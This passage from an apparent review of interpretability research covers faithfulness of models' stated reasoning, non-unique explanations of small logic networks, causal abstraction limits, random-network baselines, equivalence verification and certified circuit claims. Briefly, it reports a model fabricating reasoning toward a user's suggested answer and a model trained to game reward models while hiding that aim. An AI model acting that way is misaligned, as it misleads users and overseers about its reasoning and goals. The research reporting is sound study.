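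The model calculated 0.8 in the square-root problem, but here it wrote 0.8 because the user's answer required it. With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 could pass for the result of a rough calculation.

The team confirmed the backwards route in two ways. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. They also changed the answer that the user suggested, and the model's reasoning consistently changed to arrive at the new one. When they did this with the square root problem, the model's output included some second-guessing but always gave 8 as the square root of 64. This second test uses only outputs, so anyone who can vary a prompt can run it. It shows whether the reasoning depends on the suggestion, but not through which steps.

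Three prompts can't show how often a model's written reasoning is misleading. The team describes the examples as somewhat artificial, and they already had a clear guess about the result. They also could not explain why the model attended to the user's answer, because the graphs leave out how attention forms.

### What a model can report about itself

Some of a model's statements about itself do depend on the right internal state. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that are active by default lead the model to reply that it cannot answer a question. Features for familiar people and things suppress these default features. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about an invented "Michael Batkin". When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin plays chess. Its "I don't know" therefore depends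 on these internal features and is not just a phrase copied from its training text.

The features seem to track whether a name is familiar, which isn't the same as knowing the answer. In one case, the model recognised a researcher's name, so it tried to name one of the researcher's papers and got it wrong. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness or only a plausible guess about what the model is likely to know.

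Training may explain the difference from addition. Developers train models to decline when they lack an answer, so a false "I know" is penalized. As far as the outputs show, a model isn't penalized for describing the wrong method when its sum is correct, and people who write training examples would probably rate the schoolbook explanation as good.

Training can also teach a model to conceal something that influences it. Lindsey and colleagues examined the model that Anthropic had trained to please reward models and to conceal that aim. A feature for the reward models' mistakes was active in all 100 short conversations, whatever the topic, but in only one of the same 100 messages when they removed the conversational format. Suppressing the related features reduced the chance that the model would follow a poem with a verse about the poem from about 48% to about 12%. The model had read that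 this habit would earn high ratings. If a user had asked it why it added the verse, its training would have made an honest answer less likely.

A common reply is that people are no better at explaining how they add. Anthropic points out that even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work. An adult who knows that 6 + 9 is 15 remembers it and cannot say how the memory works. It would be unreasonable to expect a language model to list its activations.

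The model made a more ordinary mistake than that when it described how it added 36 and 59. It named the wrong steps. People can often say whether they carried a 1 or added 60 and took 1 away, but they can be wrong too, which is a reason to check both kinds of report. Still, a person who describes carrying has usually at least learned to carry, so the description has some connection with how that person does arithmetic. The model got its description from other people's accounts of their sums.

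Someone checking whether 95 is right can do the sum by carrying and ignore how the model got it. But anyone trying to predict which sums the model will get wrong should not assume that it carries. They could ask it to write out each column, including the carried digit, before it answers. To find out whether the model uses what it wrote, they could change the carried digit in the text and see whether the answer changes.

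## Small logic networks that fit many explanations

The studies of addition in language models gave several accounts of the same skill. Some of those accounts may be wrong, but it is also possible that a network has no single correct description of its method. Nobody can settle this with a language model, because it has too many possible descriptions to try. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively and counted the explanations that passed the usual tests. They almost always found more than one, and often thousands.

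### Two formulas for XOR

Their main example is exclusive or (XOR), a logic function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One formula for it is "(A or B) and not (A and B)". Another is "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". The table shows both worked out, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

| A | B | A or B | A and B | (A or B) and not (A and B) | A and not B | B and not A | (A and not B) or (B and not A) |
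|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No test of outputs can distinguish the two formulas, but their intermediate results differ. Someone who can see inside a network might look for a unit that is active when both inputs are true, or for one that is active only when A is true and B is false.

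Each network in the example has two inputs, two layers of three units and one output, which makes 18 connections. Each connection can be kept or deleted, so there are 262,144 combinations, and a computer can try them all.

### Two ways to look for an explanation

Some researchers look for a circuit first and then ask what algorithm it runs. Others start with an algorithm and look for it in the network.

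In their circuit-first search, Méloux and colleagues deleted units and connections and ran the remaining circuit as if it were a complete network. They called a circuit perfect if it still got every answer right. They then tried to match each unit in a perfect circuit with a logic function, working from the inputs towards the output. A unit matched a function if some cut-off divided its activations into 0s and 1s that agreed with the function.

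In the algorithm-first search, the researchers took a formula, assigned its intermediate results to parts of the network, and tested the assignment by swapping activations between runs. Suppose they assign "A or B" to one unit. They run the network with both inputs true and record the unit's activation. Then they run it with both inputs false but give the unit the recorded activation. In the formula, changing "A or B" to 1 while "A and B" stays 0 changes the answer from 0 to 1. If the network's answer changes the same way, the assignment passes.

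Four possible inputs give 16 ordered pairs of runs to try. Interchange intervention accuracy, a standard measure, is the share of these pairs on which the network and the formula agree. An assignment is perfect if it scores 100% for every intermediate result.

### How many explanations passed

Méloux and colleagues describe two XOR networks of this size in detail.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
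| Perfect circuits | 85 | 59 |
| Explanations of those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas tried in the algorithm-first search | 2 | 56 |
| Formulas that fitted perfectly | 2 | 4 |
| Places where those formulas fitted | 159 | 12 |

They count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Most of these explanations conflict by that standard, but it is easy to meet. The four formulas that fitted Network 2 include "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))". Both fitted the same units and differ only in which activations count as 1, so it is hard to see them as separate algorithms. The other two are related in the same way and add a redundant second check of "A or B". The formula "(A and not B) or (B and not A)" is not among the four.

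The circuit-first numbers are much larger, partly because that search has a weaker test. One circuit in Network 2 has 24 explanations. In half of them, one unit computes "not both" and another computes "neither", and in the other half the roles are reversed. Both readings fit because each unit is most active when both inputs are false, less active when one is true, and least active when both are true. Each unit therefore appears to compute "not both" with a low cut-off and "neither" with a high one.

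An intervention could distinguish these two readings. Suppose A is false and B is true, and someone gives the first unit the activation it has when both inputs are false. If the unit computes "not both", the network's answer should stay the same, because "not both" is true in either case. If it computes "neither", its value changes from 0 to 1 and the network's answer should become false. The circuit-first search includes no such swaps. This is probably one reason it accepted 114,230 explanations of a network for which the algorithm-first search accepted 12, though the circuit-first search also allowed a wider range of logic functions.

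The largest counts show how little the circuit-first search excludes. But even the stricter algorithm-first search rarely left a single explanation. When the team trained many networks on various logic functions, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect assignment in that search, and none had exactly one explanation in the circuit-first search.

As the number of units per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. The circuit-first figures are underestimates, because the team skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

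Better training did not solve the problem. Training to a much lower error only modestly reduced the number of formulas that fitted. Adding noise to the inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52 to 29 but raised the total number of explanations of those circuits from 107,000 to 285,000. Training one network on several logic functions at once lowered the counts, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had fewer units available for each.

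A language model has far more units than these networks but also far more tasks, and these differences have opposite effects on how many explanations fit. The team's one larger example was a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers contained 3,209 perfect circuits. If the earlier layers contain at least one, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### When the matching does the work

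The algorithm-first search is a simple case of causal abstraction, in which researchers match an algorithm's variables to a network's activations so that changing either has the same effect. In a language model, a variable may be spread over many units, so researchers use a map that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, each of which can stand for part of a variable. They swap some of these coordinates between two runs, convert the result back into activations and let the network finish. They train the map so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible.

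Most researchers allow only linear maps, which in practice means rotating or reflecting the axes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as all strings of text do.
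2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Under the second assumption, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the activations. It can then calculate the algorithm's variables for that input and store them in separate coordinates. After a swap, the map has to convert the changed coordinates back into activations. Under the third assumption, there are always activations that lead to the answer the algorithm would now give, and the map can output those. The network's answer then matches the algorithm's, but only because the map has carried out the algorithm.

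Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable for real networks, with some reservations. They prove that untrained transformers almost certainly satisfy the second assumption if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in theory, although language models with large vocabularies still seem able to produce every token. The fifth ensures that the network and the algorithm compute the same function. Under these assumptions, a perfect score with an unrestricted map is no evidence that they compute it the same way.

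The theorem proves that a map exists but not that anyone can find it, so the team also trained maps on language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben went out, and Ben gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Ann". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. With a non-linear map, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models of every size, although an untrained model cannot do the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that perform the task.

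However, the maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in their training. In a separate experiment on a small network that compared pairs of inputs, one of three algorithms never scored much above 50%, whichever map the team tried. The team thought the map had too little capacity. Although an unrestricted map can in principle fit almost anything, a map trained on a particular set of examples can still fail, and failure on new examples is a useful warning.

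### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the kind of situation shown. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

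*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) comes from the same French research unit as the XOR search and collects similar results for neural networks. For example, maps of the parts of an image that influenced a classifier can still look plausible when its weights have been randomised. Sparse autoencoders, which some of the auditing teams used to look for a hidden objective, have found seemingly meaningful features in untrained transformers.

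Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic function, but those results are less damaging. A network that computes XOR uses some procedure to do so, even without training, so it may well have a true explanation. By contrast, a method that finds a procedure for a task in a network that can't do the task has certainly made a mistake.

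The paper tests a popular method called the probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read information from a network's activations. Researchers usually compare a probe's accuracy with guessing. The paper instead compares probes on trained models with probes on 100 randomised versions of the same model.

| What the probe had to read | Model | Layers that beat the randomised versions |
|---|---|---|
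| Whether a text is positive or negative | BERT | None |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | The middle layers |
| The latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160M | The final layers |

Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing on positive and negative texts, often by a wide margin. A random network can do this too because it starts with information about the words, and some of that information survives random processing. For the place names, a probe could explain about 45% of the variation in location from the model's embeddings alone, and still explained 38% after they passed through randomised layers. A probe can therefore succeed without revealing anything the network has computed. The trained model may still contain the information, but this undermines the claim that its later layers computed it.

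### Ruling explanations out

One response is to restrict the maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an elaborate non-linear map fitted the giver algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, as one would hope from a test of the model's own method.

But restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks store information linearly, which may be false. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found information stored in non-linear form, including the work on number helices. A linear map could miss a variable stored that way. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even they can contribute part of the solution. The team recommends deciding case by case and admits it has no principled way to balance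 a map's complexity against its accuracy.

Restricting the maps addresses the problem the theorem raises, but it doesn't make explanations unique. Each of the 12 perfect fits in Network 2 matched an intermediate result to a single unit, which is about as simple as a map can be.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical hypothesis.

The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to randomised copies, then counts how many copies score at least as well. If none of 100 copies does, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The p-value measures how surprising the result would be if the trained network were no different from the random ones. Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. Some of these comparisons need only one extra run of the model, so computing time is not a good reason to leave them out.

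This test would catch a dead salmon, but it cannot distinguish between two explanations that both beat the random networks. To tell them apart, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more varied interventions and gives a small example. A network copies its input X into two units, A and B, and answers 1 if either unit is 1. The network still works if someone deletes either A or B. The circuits "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B" therefore all reproduce its output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no general preference for simplicity can break it because the two units are interchangeable.

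Suppose someone sets A to 1 while X is 0. The network outputs 1, but the explanation "B alone" wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out "A alone" in the same way, which leaves only "A and B". Each of the rejected explanations was partly right. The same may be true of some of the conflicting locations in the XOR networks, with each explanation describing one of several real routes through the network.

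Extra interventions address the original problem because they can rule out explanations that fit perfectly but can never add any. It is obvious which interventions to try in this example, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which ones will separate the remaining explanations, or how many it will take.

### Whether one explanation is necessary

Another response is to accept several explanations as long as each predicts what the network will do, including when someone intervenes on it. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, noting that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

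They also describe a dispute over interventions that can activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Critics argued that an explanation based on such an intervention misrepresents the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the explanation still lets people predict and control the network. Both sides can be right because they want different things from an explanation.

This response changes the question from how the network works to what a description of it is good for. That is sensible for many purposes. Someone who wants to stop a model from producing a certain answer may need only one intervention that reliably works. But the comparison with physics holds only for explanations that agree on every prediction that matters. An explanation in which a unit computes "not both" and one in which it computes "neither" can predict the same final answer for all four ordinary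 inputs and still disagree about what a swap would do, so anyone who plans to intervene on that unit has to know which is right. The response also offers little help to someone who fears that a model will behave differently in an untested situation, where explanations that have agreed so far could disagree.

### Comparing two models without explaining either

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two models share an explanation, without requiring that the explanation be specified. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Because they compare whole families of networks, they don't have to pick one circuit or explanation as the correct one.

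Nobody can list every network in such a family, so their algorithm uses a sample. It makes a variant of each model by altering components that do not contribute to the task, which should leave the model's method unchanged. It then checks whether each model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. It measures closeness by how well a linear formula can convert one set of activations into the other.

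A model's own variant should be closer about half the time if the models share a method, and nearly always if they don't. The algorithm turns the results into a score called congruity. With ten rounds there are 20 comparisons. The score is 1 if the model's own variant is closer in 10 of them, 0.5 if it is closer in 15, and 0 if it is closer in all 20.

Sun and Toneva first tested the algorithm on networks whose methods they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand as transformers. Four sort the list and compare it with the right sequence, and two use counting to detect repeated numbers. They then generated 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same procedure had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting procedures but only 0.01 between sorting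 and counting. A graded score like this could help in disputes such as the one over modular addition, where researchers disagree about how different two procedures must be to count as distinct.

The next test used the task of working out who received the drink. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of two sizes use one circuit for it and Pythia models of various sizes use another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with the earlier work. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and the researchers aren't sure why. Models in a family also share much of their design and training, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to this task.

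They also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies parts of speech. The score was 0.48 across all tokens. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions. This is suggestive, but there is no known right answer to check it against.

Sun and Toneva prove bounds that connect the similarity of two models' activations to the similarity of their explanations. The upper bound includes a term for how much the networks that implement an explanation can differ. When that term is large, similar activations guarantee little about whether the explanations are similar. In the extreme case, described by Sutter and colleagues' theorem, unrestricted maps allow almost any network to count as an implementation, so the method still depends on restricting the maps.

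The researchers made variants of GPT-2 and Pythia by altering components that earlier studies had left out of the circuit for the task. But the XOR search found many perfect circuits in a single network, and a component left out of one circuit can be part of another. Choosing a different circuit might therefore produce different variants and a different score.

Like the pragmatic view, this approach changes the question, but the new one has a practical use. The scores suggest that Pythia-2.8B handles the drink sentences in the same way as Pythia-160M, a model less than a tenth of its size. If so, researchers could study the small model and apply what they learn to the large one. But if several explanations fit the small model, researchers can't use the comparison to choose among them for the large one.

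## What can be proved or certified about a network's method

Sun and Toneva used a sample of inputs to judge whether networks share a method, so a different sample could have changed the result. Researchers can sometimes prove whether two networks give the same outputs for every input in a region, but guarantees about a network's method are newer and more limited.

### Proving that two networks agree

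Engineers often shrink a trained network by deleting connections or rounding weights, and want to know whether the smaller version still behaves like the original. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) uses two definitions of agreement. Two networks are ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by less than a tolerance ε for every input in a stated region. They are top-1 equivalent if they give the highest score to the same answer for every input in the region. If one network scores two answers 0.51 and 0.49 and the other scores them 0.49 and 0.51, their outputs agree within a tolerance of 0.05, but they choose different answers.

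Inputs such as the brightness of a pixel vary continuously, so nobody can list them all. Verification tools instead run a whole region of inputs through both networks at once. Some units pass on a positive total but replace a negative one with zero. If none of these units switches between the two within the region, the network is a linear formula there and the calculation is easy. If one does switch, the tool has to split the region and treat each part separately.

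One early tool handled pairs of networks with 84 such units in total. In the worst case, a region for that pair would split into 2^84 (about 2 × 10^25) parts. Real networks usually need far fewer parts. A tool can also avoid some splits by using a rough approximation that covers both cases. On nine test problems, this approximation cut the running time of Teuber and colleagues' tool from about 15 hours to about 41 minutes.

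No known method can decide quickly, for every pair of networks, whether the two are equivalent. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a single input on which two networks disagree, but no one knows how to give an equally short proof of agreement in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that it is possible. In *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), Teuber, Kern and colleagues proved that deciding top-1 equivalence is just as hard.

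The tool VeryDiff tracks the difference between two networks at every layer. Suppose one network multiplies an input between 0 and 1 by 0.50 and the other multiplies it by 0.49. The output ranges alone, 0 to 0.50 and 0 to 0.49, can't rule out a difference of 0.50. Tracking the difference shows that it is 0.01 times the input and so never exceeds 0.01. For ε-equivalence, VeryDiff's median speed was more than ten times that of the rival tool in eight of nine comparisons.

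Tracking differences did not help with top-1 equivalence, and the team argues that this is a limit of the whole approach. It therefore proposed a weaker requirement, that the networks agree wherever the first one is confident of its answer. VeryDiff certified this in more than four times as many test cases as a leading general-purpose verifier. Some of the test networks classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and these networks are far smaller than language models.

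A proof that two networks are equivalent doesn't show how either one works, because equivalent systems can use different procedures, as the loop and the formula did. VeryDiff's layer-by-layer bounds can show that a pruned copy has stayed close to the original internally, but they don't reveal the copy's method if the original's is unknown.

Certifying a function is even harder with only labelled examples. Examples certify a function if no other function in a stated class fits them all. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) shows that, for a simplified kind of transformer, some functions need only a modest number of examples when the class contains only the smaller transformers. The same functions can need exponentially many if the class also includes transformers with one extra attention head and slightly wider layers.

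### How an explanation can shorten a proof

Knowing a network's method can make it easier to prove something about its outputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

There are 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible lists. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. But this takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the list multiplies the work by at least 64.

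The team then worked out how the networks find the largest number. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one, and it copies what it attends to into the answer. In the list 10, 40, 25, 39, the 40 gets about 77% of the attention and the 39 gets nearly all the rest. In the harder list 39, 39, 40, 39, the 40 gets only about 53%.

The order of the numbers hardly affects the result, and the head only averages what it copies. The team could therefore prove a bound by checking only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. The last number needs separate treatment because the network produces its output at that position. This proof takes about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than trying every list would take, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. A shorter proof, with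 about 2^21 operations, guarantees only 70.2%.

The guaranteed accuracy falls because the proof has to cover the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Those small leftover effects may mostly cancel in the network, but the proof must also hold if they don't, and the worst cases build up from one component to the next. In two of the shorter proofs, the guaranteed accuracy was about three in a million, although the networks were almost always right.

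These proofs put a bound on a network's accuracy. The mathematical argument applies to any network of the same design, and a computer calculates the bound from a particular network's weights, so the bound holds even if the explanation behind the proof is wrong. A bad explanation leads to a weaker bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to assess how accurate and how simple an explanation is.

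A short proof with a strong guarantee is good evidence that the explanation captures most of what determines the network's answers. It doesn't show that the explanation is the only one that works, and small logic networks usually had several. The proof's length matters too, because trying every list gives the best possible guarantee without any explanation.

### A proof for modular addition

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to the Pizza, the procedure that averages two points on a circle and doubles the angle of the midpoint. Earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling step by running the network on every input. Yip and colleagues wanted to know how the network's 512 units carry it out.

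They found that nearly every unit works mainly on one circle and has a preferred angle φ. It is most active when the midpoint lies in that direction, and it raises the logits of answers near the angle 2φ. Adding up the contributions of all the units is like estimating the area under a curve with rectangles, one for each unit. If s is the midpoint's angle, w the angle between neighbouring numbers and c a possible answer, infinitely many units would give exactly

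∫ max(0, cos(s − φ)) cos(2φ − wc) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once round the circle. The result is highest when c is the right answer. It leaves out the Pizza's factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is the same for every unit on a circle.

With eight evenly spaced units, the total for the right answer would be between 10% too low and 18% too high, depending on where the midpoint lies. With 16 units, it would be at most 4% off.

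Yip and colleagues could bound this error for every input without running the network, using only the units' angles and weights and a limit on how steep the curve can be. In the network they studied most closely, the preferred angles on one circle are 0.054 radians apart on average. If those angles were evenly spaced, the bound would be about 13% of the curve's highest total. The real angles are less regular, so the bound is weaker.

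The computation needed for the bound grows with the number of units plus the number of possible answers, whereas trying every input means running every unit on all 3,481 pairs. The bound covers the layer that doubles the angle, not the accuracy of the whole network. The team also confirmed their account of the units in another 150 transformers.

Researchers have not extended compact proofs far beyond such tasks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) lists modular addition and more general group operations among the successes so far. According to the paper, the main obstacle to extending the method to larger models is the difficulty of writing the proofs, which people have done by hand. The paper suggests building them from a crosscoder, which breaks activations down into features much as a sparse autoencoder does, but leaves a formal proof that covers attention for later work.

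Guarantees for larger models have been weaker. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces each block of the language model TinyLlama with a simpler stand-in and records how closely the two match. A computer-checked theorem combines the block errors into a bound on the whole model's error. However, the block errors are measured on particular inputs, so the result doesn't cover every input.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements about attention itself, such as which positions receive the most. Each certificate covers one input and a limited range of small changes to it. This guarantees something about the inside of a network, but a mechanism that holds for one sentence and slight variations of it may not hold for another sentence.

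### Two systems with the same outputs

Researchers who can't prove a claim for every input can still run experiments with a known risk of error. In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask which claims about a network's internal mechanism such experiments can establish, and how many trials that takes.

They start with two systems that compute the same function. One is a recurrent network of four units. In each round, every unit reads the other three and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The units are right 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The other system is a chain in which each unit after the first copies the one before it correctly about 69.7% of the time. An experimenter sets the first unit of either system to 0 or 1, waits two rounds, and reads the first unit of the recurrent network or the third unit of the chain.

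In the chain, the output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which happens 57.8% of the time. In the recurrent network, the first unit's starting value reaches the output through all three other units. The other units' starting values each reach it twice and cancel out. For example, if the units start at 1, 0, 1, 1 and make no mistakes, the last three become 1, 0, 0 after one round, and the first then returns to 1. With mistakes, the output matches the input if an even number of the four steps go wrong. This also happens 57.8% of the time, because He and colleagues chose the chain's copying rate to make the two figures exactly equal.

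No number of these input–output trials can distinguish the systems, but the systems differ in integrated information, which measures how much a system's influence on its own past and future states depends on its parts being connected. One disputed theory identifies this quantity with consciousness. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits of integrated information, and the chain, where nothing feeds into the first unit, has zero.

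Recording a single interior unit is enough to tell the chain from the recurrent network, because after one round the chain's second unit depends only on the first, while the recurrent network's second unit depends on three others. He and colleagues calculate that this recording gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials, even if the sensor misreads 10% of them. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

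The systems match only at a delay of two rounds, so an experimenter who read the outputs after one round or three could distinguish them without looking inside. But a feed-forward twin exists for any other delay too, made by adding a fresh copy of the units for each round. A two-round twin of this four-unit network would have 12 units.

Some claims also can't be settled by recording only some of a network's units. Suppose an experimenter records three of the four units in a similar network after one round. Versions of the network with anywhere from 0 to 1.13 bits of integrated information can produce identical recordings, and the maximum for any four-unit system is 1.21 bits. More trials of the same kind don't narrow the range, but recording the fourth unit does.

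### The number of trials a claim needs

He and colleagues measure the difficulty of a claim with a quantity they call D\*, the information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false.

Suppose someone claims that an intervention on a network succeeds more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 94%. The claim would be false at any rate up to 90%, and 90% is the hardest of these to distinguish from 94%. A success is 0.94/0.90, or 1.044, times as likely at the true rate as at the false one. A failure is 0.06/0.10, or 0.6, times as likely. The evidence from several trials is the product of these ratios, so their logarithms add up. The average per trial is

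0.94 × ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102.

This is D\* for the claim. If the experimenter can choose among several kinds of trial, D\* is the value for the most informative mixture of them.

He and colleagues define a certificate as a rule for when to stop the experiment and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability that the rule asserts it must be at most α, however long the experiment runs. They prove that any rule sure to eventually certify a true claim needs at least ln(1/α)/D\* trials on average. At α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3.0, so a claim with D\* = 0.01 needs at least about 300 trials on average. No number of trials can certify a claim with D\* = 0, and D\* is 0 for the input–output trials above.

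Other certificates can come close to the minimum number of trials when α is very small, but at α = 0.05 they usually need several times as many. The table gives results for the claim that some set of at most three units in a small recurrent network passes a 90% threshold.

| Best set's success rate | Minimum average number of trials | Median number used |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 1,260 | 5,810 |
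| 91% | 5,230 | 22,500 |
| 90.5% | 21,200 | 83,700 |

Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the work needed to certify a claim, so a barely true claim takes a lot of work to certify even when the network is simple.

### Networks that need different numbers of components

The intervention in that table swaps activations between two runs. For language models, He and colleagues used the task of working out who received the drink, with pairs of sentences that differ only in which name is repeated as the giver. They swapped the activations of a few attention heads and counted the swap as a success if the model then preferred the answer to the sentence the activations came from. They define circuit size as the smallest number of components for which the swap's success rate exceeds a chosen threshold.

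They first measured it in 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each. The networks had learned to report whether a sequence of six binary digits contained an odd number of 1s, and all were 100% accurate. At a threshold of 90%, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

They then examined GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, and five models with the same architecture that another group had trained identically except for the random seed. All six models chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. The table shows how often the best swap succeeded on 2,048 pairs of prompts.

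| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed at 90% | Heads needed at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

The team tested every head individually and all 10,296 pairs, so the sizes at 90% are exact for these prompts. For larger sets, they searched only among each model's 14 most influential heads, so GPT-2 small's figure of four at 95% applies only to those heads.

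At 90%, GPT-2 small clearly differs from the other five models, since no pair of its heads works even half the time. But the seed can't fully explain this difference, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small separately. Comparing the other five with each other is cleaner, and at 95% some of them need two heads and others need three.

That second difference may be less important than it looks. The best pair succeeds 95.6% of the time in one model and 90.7% in the other, so with a 95% threshold the second model needs one more head. Similarly, between steps 200,000 and 400,000 of the seed 21 model's training, its circuit size at 95% rose from two to three and returned to two, while its best pair's success rate stayed between 93.7% and 96.3%. Anyone who reports a circuit size should therefore also give the threshold and the success rate.

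### Audits of larger models

For larger models, nobody can compute every swap in advance. He and colleagues audited seven models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters on up to three tasks each: the drink task, naming a country's capital, and answering a simple multiple-choice question.

They first searched for promising sets of heads and estimated how often each set worked. Before each audit, they recorded the claims they would test and predicted how many trials each would take. They then ran the certificates on new prompts.

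The team certified 220 of the 223 audited claims, using between 32 and 45,329 trials per claim. The number of trials fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified claims. Every certified set exceeded its threshold on a further sample of prompts.

The three failures all occurred at the 98% threshold in the smallest model. The team allowed 200,000 trials per claim, and the most frequently tested sets succeeded 98.04% to 98.10% of the time. If these rates were exact, the minimum average number of trials needed would be between about 115,000 and 730,000, so it isn't surprising that the trials ran out.

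He and colleagues registered claims only when their preliminary tests had put the best set at least slightly above the threshold, so the high success rate doesn't mean that published claims about circuits are usually right. The audits show that their method can confirm well-chosen claims and predict fairly well how much work that takes.

They also compared certificates with the common practice of trying several sets of heads on a batch of prompts and accepting the claim if any set's measured success rate exceeds the threshold. For the six GPT-2 models, they chose claims that were false by half a percentage point. The common practice accepted these claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still accepted them 16% of the time with 2,000.

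Chance alone can produce such errors. A set of heads that works on 89.5% of all prompts will work on more than 90 out of 100 random prompts about 39% of the time. Trying many sets and keeping the best result makes such errors more likely. The certificates account for both problems, and no claim passed in 3,600 audits of false claims on the GPT-2 models.

Showing that a few heads are enough takes much less computation than showing that fewer would not be. One successful set proves the first claim, but the second requires ruling out every smaller set. At a threshold of 90%, the team needed between 672 and 2,560 trials per model to rule out all the single heads. Ruling out all the pairs took about 110,000 to 330,000 trials in the models where they tried it.

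They could determine the exact circuit size in six of the 16 combinations of model and task. For naming capitals, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion each needed three. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate on this task. In the largest model they audited, they could only narrow the circuit size for the drink task to between two and seven heads.

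### What the certificates leave open

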